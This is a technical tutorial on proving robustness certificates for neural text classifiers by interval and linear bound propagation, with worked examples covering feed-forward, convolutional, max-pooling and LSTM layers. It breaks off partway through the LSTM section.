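# Certified robustness of neural text classifiers by linear bound propagation in embedding space

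## What a certified radius claims about a text classifier

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed list of categories, such as positive and negative for film reviews or subjects for news items. Most are now neural networks, and changes that a human reader would hardly notice can alter their decisions. In *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (La Malfa, Wu and colleagues, 2020), a network classified a headline about Dell leaving the low-end PC market in China as science and technology. Replacing "exits" with "misses" was enough to change the category.

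Certified robustness is a mathematical proof that no change of a stated kind and size can change the classifier's prediction for a given text. Unlike a test, the proof covers every change in the stated set, including those that nobody has tried. Size usually means distance between the vectors that represent words inside the network. The result is one number per text, called the certified radius.

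Users want correct answers from a classifier, but correctness is harder to define formally than robustness. Bollig (2026) points out in the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* that a proof of correctness would need a mathematical definition of the right answer, and that anyone who could define "a picture of a dog" in this way would probably not need a network. The same goes for "a positive review". Robustness needs no such definition because it only compares the network's answer at one input with its answers at nearby inputs. Bollig's formula requires that, for every input x in a given set and every x′ within distance ε of x, the highest-scoring class is the same for both. A network that labels every review positive satisfies this formula, so robustness does not imply correctness.

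### From words to a margin

A neural text classifier begins with a table that assigns each word (or each token, which may be a piece of a word) a vector of d real numbers, called its embedding. Designers train the table so that related words tend to get nearby vectors, though what counts as "related" depends on the training. A text of m words becomes a sequence of m vectors, padded if it is too short. La Malfa and colleagues cut film reviews at 100 words; with embeddings of 50 numbers each, a review enters the network as 5,000 numbers.

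The network uses these to compute one score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest score. The logit margin is the predicted class's score minus a rival's score. If "positive" scores 2.1 and "negative" scores 0.4, the margin is 1.7, and the prediction holds as long as the margin stays above zero. With four classes, there are three margins, one for each rival, and all must stay positive. Many classifiers then convert the scores into probabilities, but the conversion keeps their order, so a verifier can work with the margins alone.

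Verification therefore comes down to one question: how low can the margin go when the embeddings move? For two classes, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, write it as

δ(ε) = the minimum of y_c(X) − y_(1−c)(X) over all X in the perturbation ball of radius ε,

where y_c is the score of the correct class and y_(1−c) that of the other. If δ(ε) is positive, no input in the ball changes the prediction.

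### The perturbation ball

A set of positions in the text, a radius ε and a norm (a rule for measuring the length of a vector) define the ball. It contains every input whose embeddings at those positions differ from the original by at most ε and whose other embeddings are unchanged.

Three norms are in common use. The l1 norm adds up the absolute changes in all coordinates, the l2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, and the l-infinity norm is the largest absolute change in any coordinate. In a two-dimensional embedding space, the points within l2 distance 1 of the original word fill a disc. Those within l-infinity distance 1 fill a square of side 2 that just encloses the disc, and those within l1 distance 1 fill a diamond inside the disc, with its four corners on the disc's edge.

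The radius depends on the norm used to measure changes to the embedding, as a toy classifier shows. Let the text be a single word with embedding (0.6, 0.8), and let the margin be 3a + 4b − 2, where a and b are the two coordinates. The margin starts at 1.8 + 3.2 − 2 = 3. Under l-infinity, both coordinates can fall by the full radius at once, so the margin drops by 7 for each unit of radius and reaches zero at 3/7, or about 0.43. Under l1, the absolute changes to the two coordinates can add up to at most the radius. The margin falls fastest when only b changes, and it reaches zero at 3/4, or 0.75. Under l2, the radius is the straight-line distance to the boundary, which is 3/5, or 0.60.

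The differences between the norms grow in hundreds of dimensions. For a one-layer transformer on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of sentences from film reviews, Shi and colleagues report average certified radii of 2.689 in l1, 0.454 in l2 and 0.036 in l-infinity. The l1 radius is more than seventy times the l-infinity radius, but this ratio doesn't measure relative robustness because the two norms measure distance differently.

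The choice of which words may move matters as much. A radius certified for one word gives no guarantee when two words move together. In the same experiments, the average l2 radius for the one-layer SST model was 0.229 with two moving positions, about half the one-word value (though the two-word runs used shorter sentences). Papers also define the radius for several words differently. Shi and colleagues let each chosen word move independently by up to ε. La Malfa and colleagues apply one norm to the combined movement of all chosen words, so two words that each move by ε in l2 have a combined movement of 1.41ε. The definitions agree for a single word, but for several words the same ε is a stronger claim under Shi and colleagues' definition.

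### Between an attack and a proof

The maximal safe radius is the largest ε for which no point of the ball changes the prediction. When only the chosen positions may move, it equals the distance from the text to the network's decision boundary, where the top two scores tie. Papers on images more often call it the "minimum adversarial distortion". It was easy to calculate in the toy example above because the margin was a linear function. For a real network it is generally hard to calculate, so researchers estimate upper and lower bounds for it.

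An attack that finds a point where the prediction changes gives an upper bound on the maximal safe radius, which can be no larger than the distance to that point. Shi and colleagues found such points by trying every word in the vocabulary at one position at a time and keeping the nearest one that changed the predicted label. A verifier gives a lower bound by proving that the margin stays positive throughout a ball of radius ε, which means that the maximal safe radius is at least ε. The certified radius is the largest ε for which the verifier succeeds.

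The gap between the certified radius and the distance to the nearest word found to change the label varies widely. For the one-layer SST model, the average l2 figures were 0.454 from the proof and 0.658 from the word search. For a three-layer model on Yelp reviews, they were 0.072 and 1.090. If a Yelp sentence has about these values, the verifier cannot certify it at ε = 0.5, yet no single word within that distance changes the label. The sentence may or may not be safe at 0.5. "Not certified" means that the verifier found no proof, not that the sentence is vulnerable. The verifier's imprecision may not explain the whole gap, since the search tried only real words, and some point between words might change the prediction at a shorter distance.

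A failed attack does not prove that a classifier is robust. For the headline "dutch retailer beats local download market", La Malfa and colleagues searched for replacements that would change the category and found none at any of 42 positions. That is encouraging, but it certifies nothing, because the search covered only a fixed number of nearby words and discarded those of the wrong grammatical type. Scores such as CLEVER also give no guarantee. CLEVER estimates the safe radius from how steeply the network's output changes near the input, and the estimate can be above or below the true radius. *POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) found CLEVER values similar to the distances at which attacks succeeded.

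### Why verifiers settle for a lower bound

A verifier is sound if everything it certifies is true, and complete if it certifies everything that is true. A verifier that is both could be used to find the maximal safe radius to any precision by binary search. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes this procedure, which starts with the interval between zero and the distance of a known attack and repeatedly tests the midpoint. If the verifier certifies the midpoint, it becomes the new lower bound; otherwise, it becomes the new upper bound. At that time, sound verification was possible only for networks of a few hundred nodes.

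The verification problem is to decide whether some input that satisfies given linear inequalities produces an output that satisfies others, for example whether any point in an l-infinity ball lets the rival class win. This problem is NP-complete even for networks whose only nonlinear operation is the ReLU, the simplest in common use, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. No known algorithm solves every such problem in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Katz and colleagues announced the result in 2017 along with their exact verifier, Reluplex. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found and repaired gaps in the proof.

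Their argument also shows that the difficulty comes from the number of possible combinations of ReLU states. If we know in advance whether each ReLU's input is negative, the network reduces to a linear function, and linear programming, a standard and fast method, settles the question. But 300 ReLUs have 2 to the power 300 combinations, or about 10 to the power 90. Some algorithms skip most of them on many networks, but none is guaranteed to do so on every network. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem remains NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

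Even approximating the radius with a guaranteed error is hard in the worst case. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proves that, for the l1 norm, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a lower bound within a factor of roughly ln n of the true value unless P = NP, where n is the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9. Typical networks may allow closer approximations. On small networks where Reluplex could compute exact answers, the paper's bounds were a half to a third of the exact values and took less than a ten-thousandth of the time to compute. Reluplex could take a few hours for one input to a network with 300 hidden neurons.

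Linear bound propagation encloses each nonlinear operation between linear functions, which makes the calculation fast and keeps it sound but gives up completeness. This tradeoff is easier to justify for text classifiers, because the recurrent and attention-based networks that process language contain smooth nonlinear functions and products of variables. No finite set of linear pieces reproduces such operations exactly, so the slow method of checking every ReLU pattern does not carry over to these networks.

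### One text, a test set, a change of wording

A certified radius applies only to one text, one set of perturbed positions and one norm. Papers usually report averages over small samples. Shi and colleagues used ten sentences in their main experiments, and La Malfa and colleagues used 100 texts per dataset in theirs. An average is useful for comparing verifiers or networks, but it does not guarantee robustness for any text outside the sample.

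Certified accuracy is the fraction of test texts that the network classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds on a perturbation set fixed in advance. Because the label must be correct, the network that calls everything positive no longer gets a perfect score. Two classifiers can have the same average radius but different certified accuracies. Suppose both label every test text correctly, but one has a certified radius of 0.1 on every text, while the other has 0.2 on half of them and zero on the rest. Both average 0.1, but their certified accuracies are 100% and 50% at ε = 0.1, and 0% and 50% at ε = 0.15.

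A certified radius describes a ball in embedding space, defined by distance alone, within which the classifier's prediction does not change. A user who hears that a classifier is robust will probably think of synonyms and paraphrases instead. La Malfa and colleagues note that the ball contains meaningless texts as well as meaningful ones, and which real words fall inside it depends on the embedding. If the certified radius for a word exceeds the diameter of the embedding space, replacing that word with any other cannot change the prediction. La Malfa and colleagues obtained such certificates for some film reviews, using a convolutional network with small embeddings trained for the task. This guarantee is strong but odd, since a reader might well want the verdict on a review to change when "excellent" becomes "dreadful".

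### From images to text

The method came to text from image recognition. In 2018 Weng and colleagues published Fast-Lin, which propagates linear bounds through ReLU networks, and tested it on image classifiers with up to seven layers and more than 10,000 neurons. Zhang and colleagues extended it to other activation functions the same year with CROWN. In 2019 Ko and colleagues published POPQORN, which covers recurrent networks, the kind that read a text word by word. They describe it as the first method to give such networks a robustness guarantee, and they argue that for language, changes to a single word deserve particular attention.

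In 2020, La Malfa and colleagues applied POPQORN and its convolutional counterpart, CNN-Cert, to sentiment and news classifiers. Shi and colleagues published a verifier for transformers the same year. Their transformers had at most three layers and were trained from scratch, because large pre-trained models such as BERT were too hard to verify tightly.

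## Carrying linear bounds through a feed-forward network

The verifiers for recurrent networks and transformers extend a procedure that researchers first worked out for feed-forward networks, in which each layer passes its output only to the next one. A text classifier of this kind might join the embeddings of all its words into one long vector x and send it through a few layers. Layer k multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W(k), adds a vector of biases b(k), and applies an activation function σ, such as ReLU, to each resulting number:

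z(k) = W(k) a(k−1) + b(k) and a(k) = σ(z(k)), starting from a(0) = x.

Each entry of z(k) is the input of one neuron, and the matching entry of a(k) is that neuron's output. The margin is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs plus a constant. Everything except σ is therefore linear, so the verifier only has to approximate σ.

The following classifier is small enough to verify by hand. Its input is a single word, "good", with embedding (1, 1). Perturbations stay within an l-infinity ball of radius ε around this embedding, so each coordinate can move by up to ε independently.

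z1 = x1 + x2
z2 = x1 − x2
margin = ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2) − 0.5

At "good", z1 is 2, z2 is 0 and the margin is 1.5.

### The range of each neuron

Before it can approximate an activation, the verifier needs to know which inputs the neuron can receive. Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the cheapest way to find out. It carries a lowest and a highest value for each neuron from layer to layer. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, write each interval as a centre μ and a half-width r. A linear layer changes them to

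μ(new) = W μ + b and r(new) = |W| r,

where |W| is the matrix W with every weight replaced by its absolute value. An activation that never decreases, such as ReLU or tanh, maps the lowest input to the lowest output and the highest to the highest. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

In the example, z1 lies between 2 − 2ε and 2 + 2ε, and z2 lies between −2ε and 2ε. As long as ε is at most 1, z1 cannot be negative, so ReLU(z1) has the same range as z1, while ReLU(z2) lies between 0 and 2ε. IBP takes the lowest value of the first and the highest value of the second:

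margin ≥ (2 − 2ε) − 2ε − 0.5 = 1.5 − 4ε.

This is positive for ε below 0.375, which is the radius that IBP certifies.

No word reaches that worst case. z1 is lowest only when both coordinates fall by ε, and z2 is highest only when x1 rises by ε and x2 falls by ε. x1 cannot be 1 − ε and 1 + ε at once, but IBP still combines the two extremes because intervals don't record which input produced which value. The separate ranges of z1 and z2 are exact, and the error appears only when IBP combines them.

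### Two lines around each activation

Linear bound propagation keeps the connection to the inputs by replacing each neuron's activation with a linear relaxation, a pair of linear functions that bound the activation from below and above over the neuron's range.

For a ReLU whose input lies between l and u, there is nothing to approximate if the range does not cross zero. If l ≥ 0, the output equals the input, and if u ≤ 0, the output is zero. Only an unstable neuron, with l < 0 < u, needs a relaxation:

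α z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u (z − l) / (u − l), for any slope α between 0 and 1.

The upper line is the chord that joins the graph's two endpoints, (l, 0) and (u, u). The ReLU is convex, so this chord never passes below the graph. The lower line is valid because αz is at most 0 when z is negative and at most z when z is positive.

Every slope between 0 and 1 is sound, but the choice affects how tight the result is. If the range is −1 to 3, the chord is 0.75(z + 1). A lower line with the same slope as the chord leaves an area of 3 between the two lines. With slope 0 the area is 6, and with slope 1 it is 2. A common rule minimises the area by picking slope 1 when u is larger than |l| and slope 0 when it is smaller. A small area usually helps, but it does not guarantee the best bound on the margin, and later methods optimise the slopes to improve that bound. A verifier can also avoid the relaxation by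 splitting the neuron into its two cases, but it must then solve two problems instead of one.

Tanh has no straight pieces, so every input range wider than a single point needs a relaxation. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, use the fact that tanh curves upward for negative inputs and downward for positive ones. On a range of positive inputs, the chord lies below the curve and any tangent lies above it. Between 0 and 1, for example, the chord is 0.76z and the tangent at 0.5 is about 0.79z + 0.07. On a range of negative inputs, the chord lies above the curve and any tangent lies below it.

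If the range crosses zero, the upper line starts at the left endpoint of the curve and touches the curve again at some point d ≥ 0. The lower line starts at the right endpoint and touches the curve at some point d ≤ 0. No formula gives either d, so the verifier finds them numerically. For tanh on the range −1 to 1, the upper line touches at about d = 0.46, has a slope of 0.82 and is never more than 0.11 above the curve. If a line would touch the curve only beyond the end of the range, the verifier uses the chord instead. The same rules apply to sigmoid and arctan, which have the same shape as tanh.

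### From the margin back to the embedding

With these lines in hand, the verifier starts at the margin and works towards the input. At each stage it has a linear lower bound of the form

margin ≥ A(k) · a(k) + d(k),

where the row of coefficients A(k) contains one number for each neuron in layer k. To move one layer back, the verifier replaces each neuron's output by one of its two lines. It takes the lower line if the neuron's coefficient is positive or zero and the upper line if the coefficient is negative. It then writes out the neuron's input z(k) in terms of the previous layer. If s and t are the slopes and intercepts of the chosen lines, the new bound has

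A(k−1) = (A(k) ⊙ s) W(k) and d(k−1) = d(k) + A(k) · (s ⊙ b(k) + t),

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

We can prove the bound sound by induction, working backward from the last hidden layer. There the bound holds with equality, because the margin is a linear function of that layer's outputs. Now suppose that it holds at layer k. Replacing a neuron's output with a lower bound where its coefficient is positive, or with an upper bound where its coefficient is negative, can only lower the right-hand side, so the right-hand side still doesn't exceed the margin. Writing z(k) in terms of the previous layer is exact and leaves the right-hand side unchanged. Repeating these steps carries the bound back to x. It holds everywhere in the ball, provided that every neuron's input stays within the range for which the verifier drew its lines.

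In the example, the margin starts with coefficients 1 and −1 and the constant −0.5. For ε below 1, the first neuron is stable and its output is simply z1. The second is unstable with l = −2ε and u = 2ε. Its coefficient is negative, so it needs its upper line, which is 0.5(z2 + 2ε), or 0.5·z2 + ε. Substitution gives

margin ≥ z1 − 0.5·z2 − ε − 0.5
= (x1 + x2) − 0.5(x1 − x2) − ε − 0.5
= 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.5 − ε.

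The movement of x1 raises z1 and z2 together, and the two effects partly cancel. IBP counted both at full size.

### The worst point of the ball

The verifier now has a linear function of the embedding and needs its lowest value over the ball. This step, concretisation, has an exact solution:

lowest value of A · x + d = A · x0 + d − ε ‖A‖q, with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Here x0 is the original embedding, p is the norm that defines the ball, and q is its dual norm. The formula follows from Hölder's inequality, which bounds how much a movement of length ε can change a weighted sum. For an l-infinity ball, the dual norm is l1, so the verifier adds up the absolute coefficients. For an l1 ball it takes the largest absolute coefficient, and for an l2 ball it takes the Euclidean length of the coefficient vector. In the earlier toy classifier with margin 3a + 4b − 2, the dual norms are 7 for the l-infinity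 ball, 4 for the l1 ball and 5 for the l2 ball.

For "good", the linear bound equals 1.5 − ε at the original embedding, and the absolute coefficients 0.5 and 1.5 add up to 2. The certified lower bound is therefore

margin ≥ 1.5 − ε − 2ε = 1.5 − 3ε,

and the certified radius is 0.5.

The exact minimum can also be calculated here. While z1 is positive, the margin equals x2 + min(x1, x2) − 0.5. Its lowest value in the ball is 1.5 − 2ε, so the maximal safe radius is 0.75. The linear bound is lowest at (1 − ε, 1 − ε), where z2 is zero. At that point the ReLU outputs 0, but the chord's height is ε. This gap is the entire difference between the linear bound's minimum, 1.5 − 3ε, and the exact minimum, 1.5 − 2ε.

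Under l1, the relaxation does not loosen the bound for the same network. The range of z2 narrows to [−ε, ε], the chord becomes 0.5(z2 + ε), and the bound is 1.5 − 2ε, which gives the true l1 radius of 0.75. The worst-case perturbation now changes only x2 and puts z2 at the upper end of its range, where the chord meets the ReLU. How much a relaxation loosens the bound therefore depends on where the neuron's input falls in its range when the margin is lowest.

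In a text, words that are held fixed contribute constants to the bound. For each word that may move, Shi and colleagues subtract ε times the dual norm of that word's coefficient vector. If two such words have coefficient vectors of l2 length 3 and 4, the margin can drop by 7ε. If ε instead limits the combined l2 movement of both words, as in La Malfa and colleagues' definition, the subtracted term is ε times the dual norm of the two vectors joined together, and the drop is 5ε.

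### Deeper layers and their cost

In a network with several hidden layers, the verifier needs a range for each neuron's input before it can bound that neuron with lines. Weng and colleagues compute these ranges one layer at a time, using the same procedure that bounds the margin. In the first layer, the neurons' inputs are linear functions of x, so concretisation gives exact ranges. In each later layer, they treat each neuron's input as the output of a smaller network, bound it from below and above by backward substitution, and use the resulting range to relax the neuron. They bound the margin last. Since the first layer's ranges are correct, its lines are too, which makes the second layer's ranges correct, and so on through the network. This establishes that the ranges are correct, which the soundness proof had assumed.

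The repeated substitution takes most of the computation time. For a network of m layers with n neurons each, Zhang and colleagues give the running time as O(m²n³), so doubling the depth takes about four times as long and doubling the width about eight times. Using intervals from IBP as the ranges would be faster and still sound. But those intervals are wider, which makes more neurons unstable and moves their chords further from the ReLU, so the bounds are looser in every later layer.

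### Cancellation

The relaxation accounts for only part of the difference between IBP and linear bounds. If we move the original word in the example to (2, 1), the margin is again 1.5, but z2 is now 1, so for ε below 0.5 both neurons are stable and the network is linear throughout the ball. In backward substitution, x1 cancels and the margin becomes 2·x2 − 0.5, which gives the exact bound 1.5 − 2ε. IBP still gives 1.5 − 4ε, although there is no nonlinearity to approximate.

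This happens because backward substitution multiplies the signed weight matrices before taking absolute values, while IBP takes absolute values at every layer before multiplying. In the changed example, multiplying the output weights (1, −1) by the first layer's weights gives (0, 2), whose absolute values add up to 2. Taking absolute values first, as IBP does, gives (2, 2), which adds up to 4. Positive and negative paths from the same input can therefore cancel only in backward substitution. With more layers, IBP can count the same movement more times.

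In *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) distinguish the backward mode described above from a forward mode, which bounds every neuron by linear functions of the input x and propagates these functions layer by layer. Forward linear bounds are better than intervals because they retain the dependence on x. But each unstable neuron now has a gap between its lower and upper functions, and a linear layer multiplies these gaps by |W|. The absolute weights therefore accumulate again, now multiplying the relaxation errors. In backward mode, the verifier first sums the coefficients over all paths from a neuron to the margin, so only the net coefficient multiplies that neuron's error, which vanishes if the paths cancel.

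Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, describe a network whose proof succeeds only when the difference between the class scores is bounded directly. The first layer computes x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, with both inputs between −1 and 1, and a neuron in the second layer adds the two ReLU outputs. Interval arithmetic gives this neuron an upper bound of 4 and backward substitution gives 3, while the true maximum is 2. The final class scores are p + q + 1 and q, where p and q are outputs of the second hidden layer. Bounding the scores separately shows that the first is at least 1 and the second at most 2, so the margin could be as low as −1 and the proof fails. Subtracting the scores first cancels the uncertain neuron q and leaves p + 1, which has a lower bound of 1, so the proof succeeds.

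For this reason, verifiers bound the margin directly. Weng and colleagues subtract the rival's row of output weights from the predicted class's row and use the result as the weights of a single output. Gowal and colleagues make the same change to IBP by merging the last linear layer with the margin. This avoids one loss of precision, but those in the earlier layers remain.

IBP is much more useful on networks trained for it. Gowal and colleagues added the IBP bound to the training objective and gradually raised ε, which produced networks on which the normally loose bounds were tight. On the MNIST handwritten digits, with an l-infinity radius of 0.3, this reduced the share of test images without a proof of correct classification to 8.05%, from 19.32% for the best earlier method. An exact solver with a time limit did the final checking, so the figure does not depend on IBP alone. For a classifier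 trained in the ordinary way, IBP's intervals are often too wide to prove anything useful.

### Searching for the radius

So far, the procedure has checked whether a ball of fixed radius ε can be certified. In the two-neuron example, the limit on ε could be found directly from the bound 1.5 − 3ε. In a larger network, ε also changes the ranges, the chords and the choice of lower slopes, and Zhang and colleagues note that this makes an explicit formula hard to obtain. They use binary search instead, recomputing the bounds at each radius they try. Certifying one radius also certifies all smaller ones, since the smaller balls lie inside the larger one. With several classes, the verifier finds a radius for each rival class and keeps the smallest.

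*Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (Xiao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses a search that starts at a radius of 0.005, caps the radius at 1 and runs for 15 rounds. After a success, the radius doubles or moves to the midpoint of the remaining interval, whichever is smaller. For "good", the radius would double until the search failed at 0.64. The search would then succeed at 0.48, fail at 0.56 and 0.52, and converge on 0.5. The limit of 1 suits small perturbations of images, but it would be too low for some text classifiers, such as the one-layer SST transformer under l1.

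Real words can now take their places around "good":

| Word | Embedding | l-infinity distance from "good" | Margin | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | (1, 1) | 0 | 1.5 | original |
| fine | (0.7, 1.2) | 0.3 | 1.4 | certified |
| decent | (0.4, 0.9) | 0.6 | 0.8 | safe, not certified |
| bad | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.8 | −0.1 | class changes |

"Fine" is close enough for IBP to certify it as well. "Decent" lies beyond the certified radius of 0.5 but within the maximal safe radius of 0.75, and running the network on it once confirms that it is harmless. A search through these four words would find "bad", which shows that the maximal safe radius is at most 0.8. The prediction starts to fail at 0.75, for instance at (0.25, 0.25), which is not the embedding of any word.

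### Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly

Several groups derived nearly the same algorithm in different ways. Fast-Lin, by Weng and colleagues, gives the lower line of every unstable ReLU the same slope as its chord. The lower and upper bounds on the output therefore share the same coefficients, which reduces computation. Wong and Kolter had used the dual of a linear program, and Weng and colleagues found that for one choice of dual variables the two methods compute the layer-by-layer bounds in the same way.

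CROWN, by Zhang and colleagues, lets the two lines have different slopes, with Fast-Lin as a special case. It can therefore use the area rule for ReLU and handle tanh, sigmoid and arctan. On an image classifier with seven layers of 1,024 neurons, CROWN raised the average certified l2 radius by 26% over Fast-Lin, from 0.059 to 0.075, while the time per image rose from about 13 to 22 seconds. On a four-layer MNIST network, the improvement was 19 to 21%, depending on the norm. Both methods were tested on the same networks and the same 100 images, so the gain comes only from the slopes of the lower lines.

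DeepPoly, by Singh and colleagues, comes from program verification, where abstract interpretation is an established technique for tracking sets of possible values through a program. Each neuron gets one linear lower bound, one linear upper bound and a numerical interval. The tightest description of an unstable ReLU would need two lower lines, 0 and z. Singh and colleagues allow only one because substituting both into a sum of p such neurons with positive weights would produce 2 to the power p possible lower bounds. They choose between slopes 0 and 1 by area, as CROWN does. For tanh they use a simpler rule that needs no numerical search but can give much looser bounds. On the range from −1 to 1, their upper line is about −0.08 at the left end, while CROWN's line touches the curve there, at −0.76.

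A general-purpose solver could look for the best combination of all these lines instead of using lines fixed in advance. On a two-layer MNIST network with 1,024 neurons per layer, Weng and colleagues compared Fast-Lin with a method based on linear programming. The solver raised the average l-infinity radius by about 10%, from 0.0308 to 0.0339, but took 20.8 seconds per image instead of 0.16. The closed formulas give somewhat looser bounds but are much faster, which matters when the binary search repeats the whole calculation a dozen times or more for every text.

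The soundness proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. Singh and colleagues designed DeepPoly to remain sound under floating-point rounding, and they criticise Reluplex and Fast-Lin because they do not. Rounding errors are unlikely to matter when the bound on the margin is well above zero. But binary search for the certified radius drives that bound towards zero, so the last digits of the radius are less reliable than the first.

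Xu and colleagues prove backward propagation sound for any network whose operations form a graph without loops, not only for a simple chain of layers. When an output feeds several later operations, the procedure adds up the coefficients from all of them before moving further back. The software by Xu and colleagues derives the bounds automatically, much as standard tools derive gradients, as long as each operation has its own linear relaxation. This relaxation consists of two lines for an activation with one input, and planes for a product of two variables.

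## Convolutional and recurrent text classifiers

Convolutional text classifiers process a few neighbouring words at a time, and recurrent ones process the text word by word. Linear bound propagation works for convolutional networks once a relaxation for max-pooling is added. Recurrent networks are harder to bound because the most common kind multiplies computed values together at every word.

### Convolution over word positions

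A convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position in the text. A filter of width 2 has two weight vectors, v1 and v2, and its output at position i is

z_i = v1 · x_i + v2 · x_(i+1) + b,

where x_i is the embedding of word i. A four-word text gives three outputs, and their weights form a matrix:

| | x_1 | x_2 | x_3 | x_4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z_1 | v1 | v2 | 0 | 0 |
| z_2 | 0 | v1 | v2 | 0 |
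| z_3 | 0 | 0 | v1 | v2 |

Convolution is an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant), like the layers of a feed-forward network, so backward substitution works on it unchanged.

But storing the whole matrix would be wasteful. For a 100-word review with embeddings of 50 numbers, a filter of width 3 has 98 outputs, and each depends on only 150 of the 5,000 input numbers, so about 97% of the matrix is zero. *CNN-Cert* (Boopathy, Weng and colleagues, 2018) avoids this by keeping the linear bounds in the form of a convolution. Passing a bound back through two layers of width 3 gives a filter that covers five words, however long the text is. The combined filter's weights vary by position because each neuron has its own relaxation slopes. On image classifiers, Boopathy and colleagues report speed-ups of up to 17 times over Fast-Lin and up to 366 times over a method based on linear programming,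 with similar or better bounds.

### Max-pooling

Texts vary in length, but the final layer needs a fixed number of inputs. Many text classifiers solve this with max-pooling, which keeps only the largest output of each filter. If a filter responds to phrases like "waste of time", the pooled value is its strongest response anywhere in the text.

The maximum of several variables is not linear, so it needs a relaxation. The lower bound is easy, since the maximum is at least as large as any one of its inputs. The upper bound is harder. Suppose that a filter has two outputs, x1 between 0 and 4 and x2 between 1 and 2. The CNN-Cert formula gives

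max(x1, x2) ≤ 0.6·x1 + 0.4·x2 + 1.2.

The bound is exact when x1 = 4 and x2 = 1, and when x1 = 0 and x2 = 2. But when both outputs are at their highest, it is 4.4, although the maximum cannot exceed 4.

MaxLin, the verifier by Xiao and colleagues, uses only the input with the highest upper limit. If that is input i, with range l_i to u_i, and u_j is the second-highest upper limit, the bound is

max ≤ u_j + (x_i − l_i)(u_i − u_j)/(u_i − l_i).

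In the example, this is 2 + 0.5·x1, which never exceeds 4. If l_i is at least u_j, input i always has the largest value, and MaxLin uses x_i itself as an exact upper bound. For the lower bound, it uses the input whose range has the highest midpoint.

The two upper bounds in the example have the same average height, so they are equally tight by volume. They differ in tightness when the verifier combines pooling with the layer before it. Xiao and colleagues prove that if pooling follows a ReLU relaxed by its chord, their upper bound is the tightest by volume for the two operations together. An earlier method, Ti-Lin, minimises the volume for pooling alone.

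To measure the effect, Xiao and colleagues changed only the pooling bounds inside CNN-Cert. On a five-layer MNIST network, the average certified l-infinity radius rose from 0.013 with the original bounds to 0.018 with Ti-Lin and 0.027 with MaxLin. This was the largest gain, and each average covers only ten images. The original bounds and MaxLin both took about 8 minutes per image. In one comparison, on a network with sigmoid activations, the 3DCertify method certified a radius 1.4% larger than MaxLin did, but took five times as long.

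These experiments used image classifiers, which usually pool over small windows. A text classifier may pool over the whole text, which can make verification easier. If the embedding of one word in a 100-word review is perturbed, at most three outputs of a width-3 filter change and at least 95 stay fixed. If one of the fixed outputs is larger than the upper bounds of all the changing ones, the perturbation cannot affect the pooled value. MaxLin handles this case exactly, so its relaxation adds no error.

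### One step of an LSTM

The simplest recurrent network keeps a vector called the hidden state and updates it at each word:

a(k) = tanh(W a(k−1) + U x(k) + b).

Here x(k) is the embedding of word k, and the margin is a linear function of the last hidden state. Unrolled over the text, the network is a feed-forward network with one layer per word. All layers share the same weights, and each receives a new word. Backward substitution starts at the last word. Each step leaves a term for the current word and rewrites the rest of the bound in terms of the previous hidden state. The result is a linear bound in all the embeddings, which the verifier concretises as usual.

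Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) add a second vector, the cell state c, which can preserve information over many words. At each word, the network computes four vectors, y_f, y_i, y_g and y_o, each an affine function of x(k) and a(k−1). It then updates its two states:

c(k) = sigmoid(y_f) ⊙ c(k−1) + sigmoid(y_i) ⊙ tanh(y_g)
a(k) = sigmoid(y_o) ⊙ tanh(c(k)).

The sigmoid values lie between 0 and 1 and act as gates. The forget gate, sigmoid(y_f), sets how much of the old cell state is kept. The input gate, sigmoid(y_i), sets how much new content is added to the cell state, and the output gate, sigmoid(y_o), sets how much of the cell state passes to the hidden state.

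Suppose that, for a single entry of each vector, the old cell state is 0.8, y_f = 2, y_i = −1, y_g = 1 and y_o = 0.5. The forget gate is 0.88, which reduces the old value from 0.8 to 0.70. The input gate is 0.27 and the new content is 0.76, which adds 0.20. The new cell state is 0.91. The output gate is 0.62, so the hidden state is 0.62 × tanh(0.91), or about 0.45.

All three products in an LSTM cell are hard for the verifier to bound, because both factors can change when a word's embedding changes. Two of them have the form sigmoid(x) times tanh(y). The third, the forget gate times the old cell state, has the form sigmoid(x) times y.

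### Bounding planes in POPQORN

Relaxing the two factors separately does not work, because the product of two linear functions is generally quadratic and backward substitution needs a linear one. Replacing the product by its lowest and highest values would be sound, but it would lose the connection to the words, as IBP does. POPQORN, the verifier by Ko and colleagues, instead encloses each product between two bounding planes, which are linear functions of both variables:

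α v + β z + γ ≤ sigmoid(v) · z ≤ α′ v + β′ z + γ′.

Suppose v lies between 0 and 2 and z between 0 and 1. Sigmoid(v) is then at least 0.5, so 0.5z is a valid lower plane for the product z · sigmoid(v). Another is 0.88z + 0.19v − 0.38. For any fixed v, both this plane and the product are linear in z, so it is enough to compare them at z = 0 and z = 1. At z = 0, the product is zero and the plane is 0.19v − 0.38, which is never positive. At z = 1, the product is sigmoid(v) and the plane is 0.5 + 0.19v, which never exceeds sigmoid(v) in this range. The first plane is exact when v = 0, and the second is almost exact when v = 2. Both have an average height of 0.25, so the volume between the plane and the product is the same for each.

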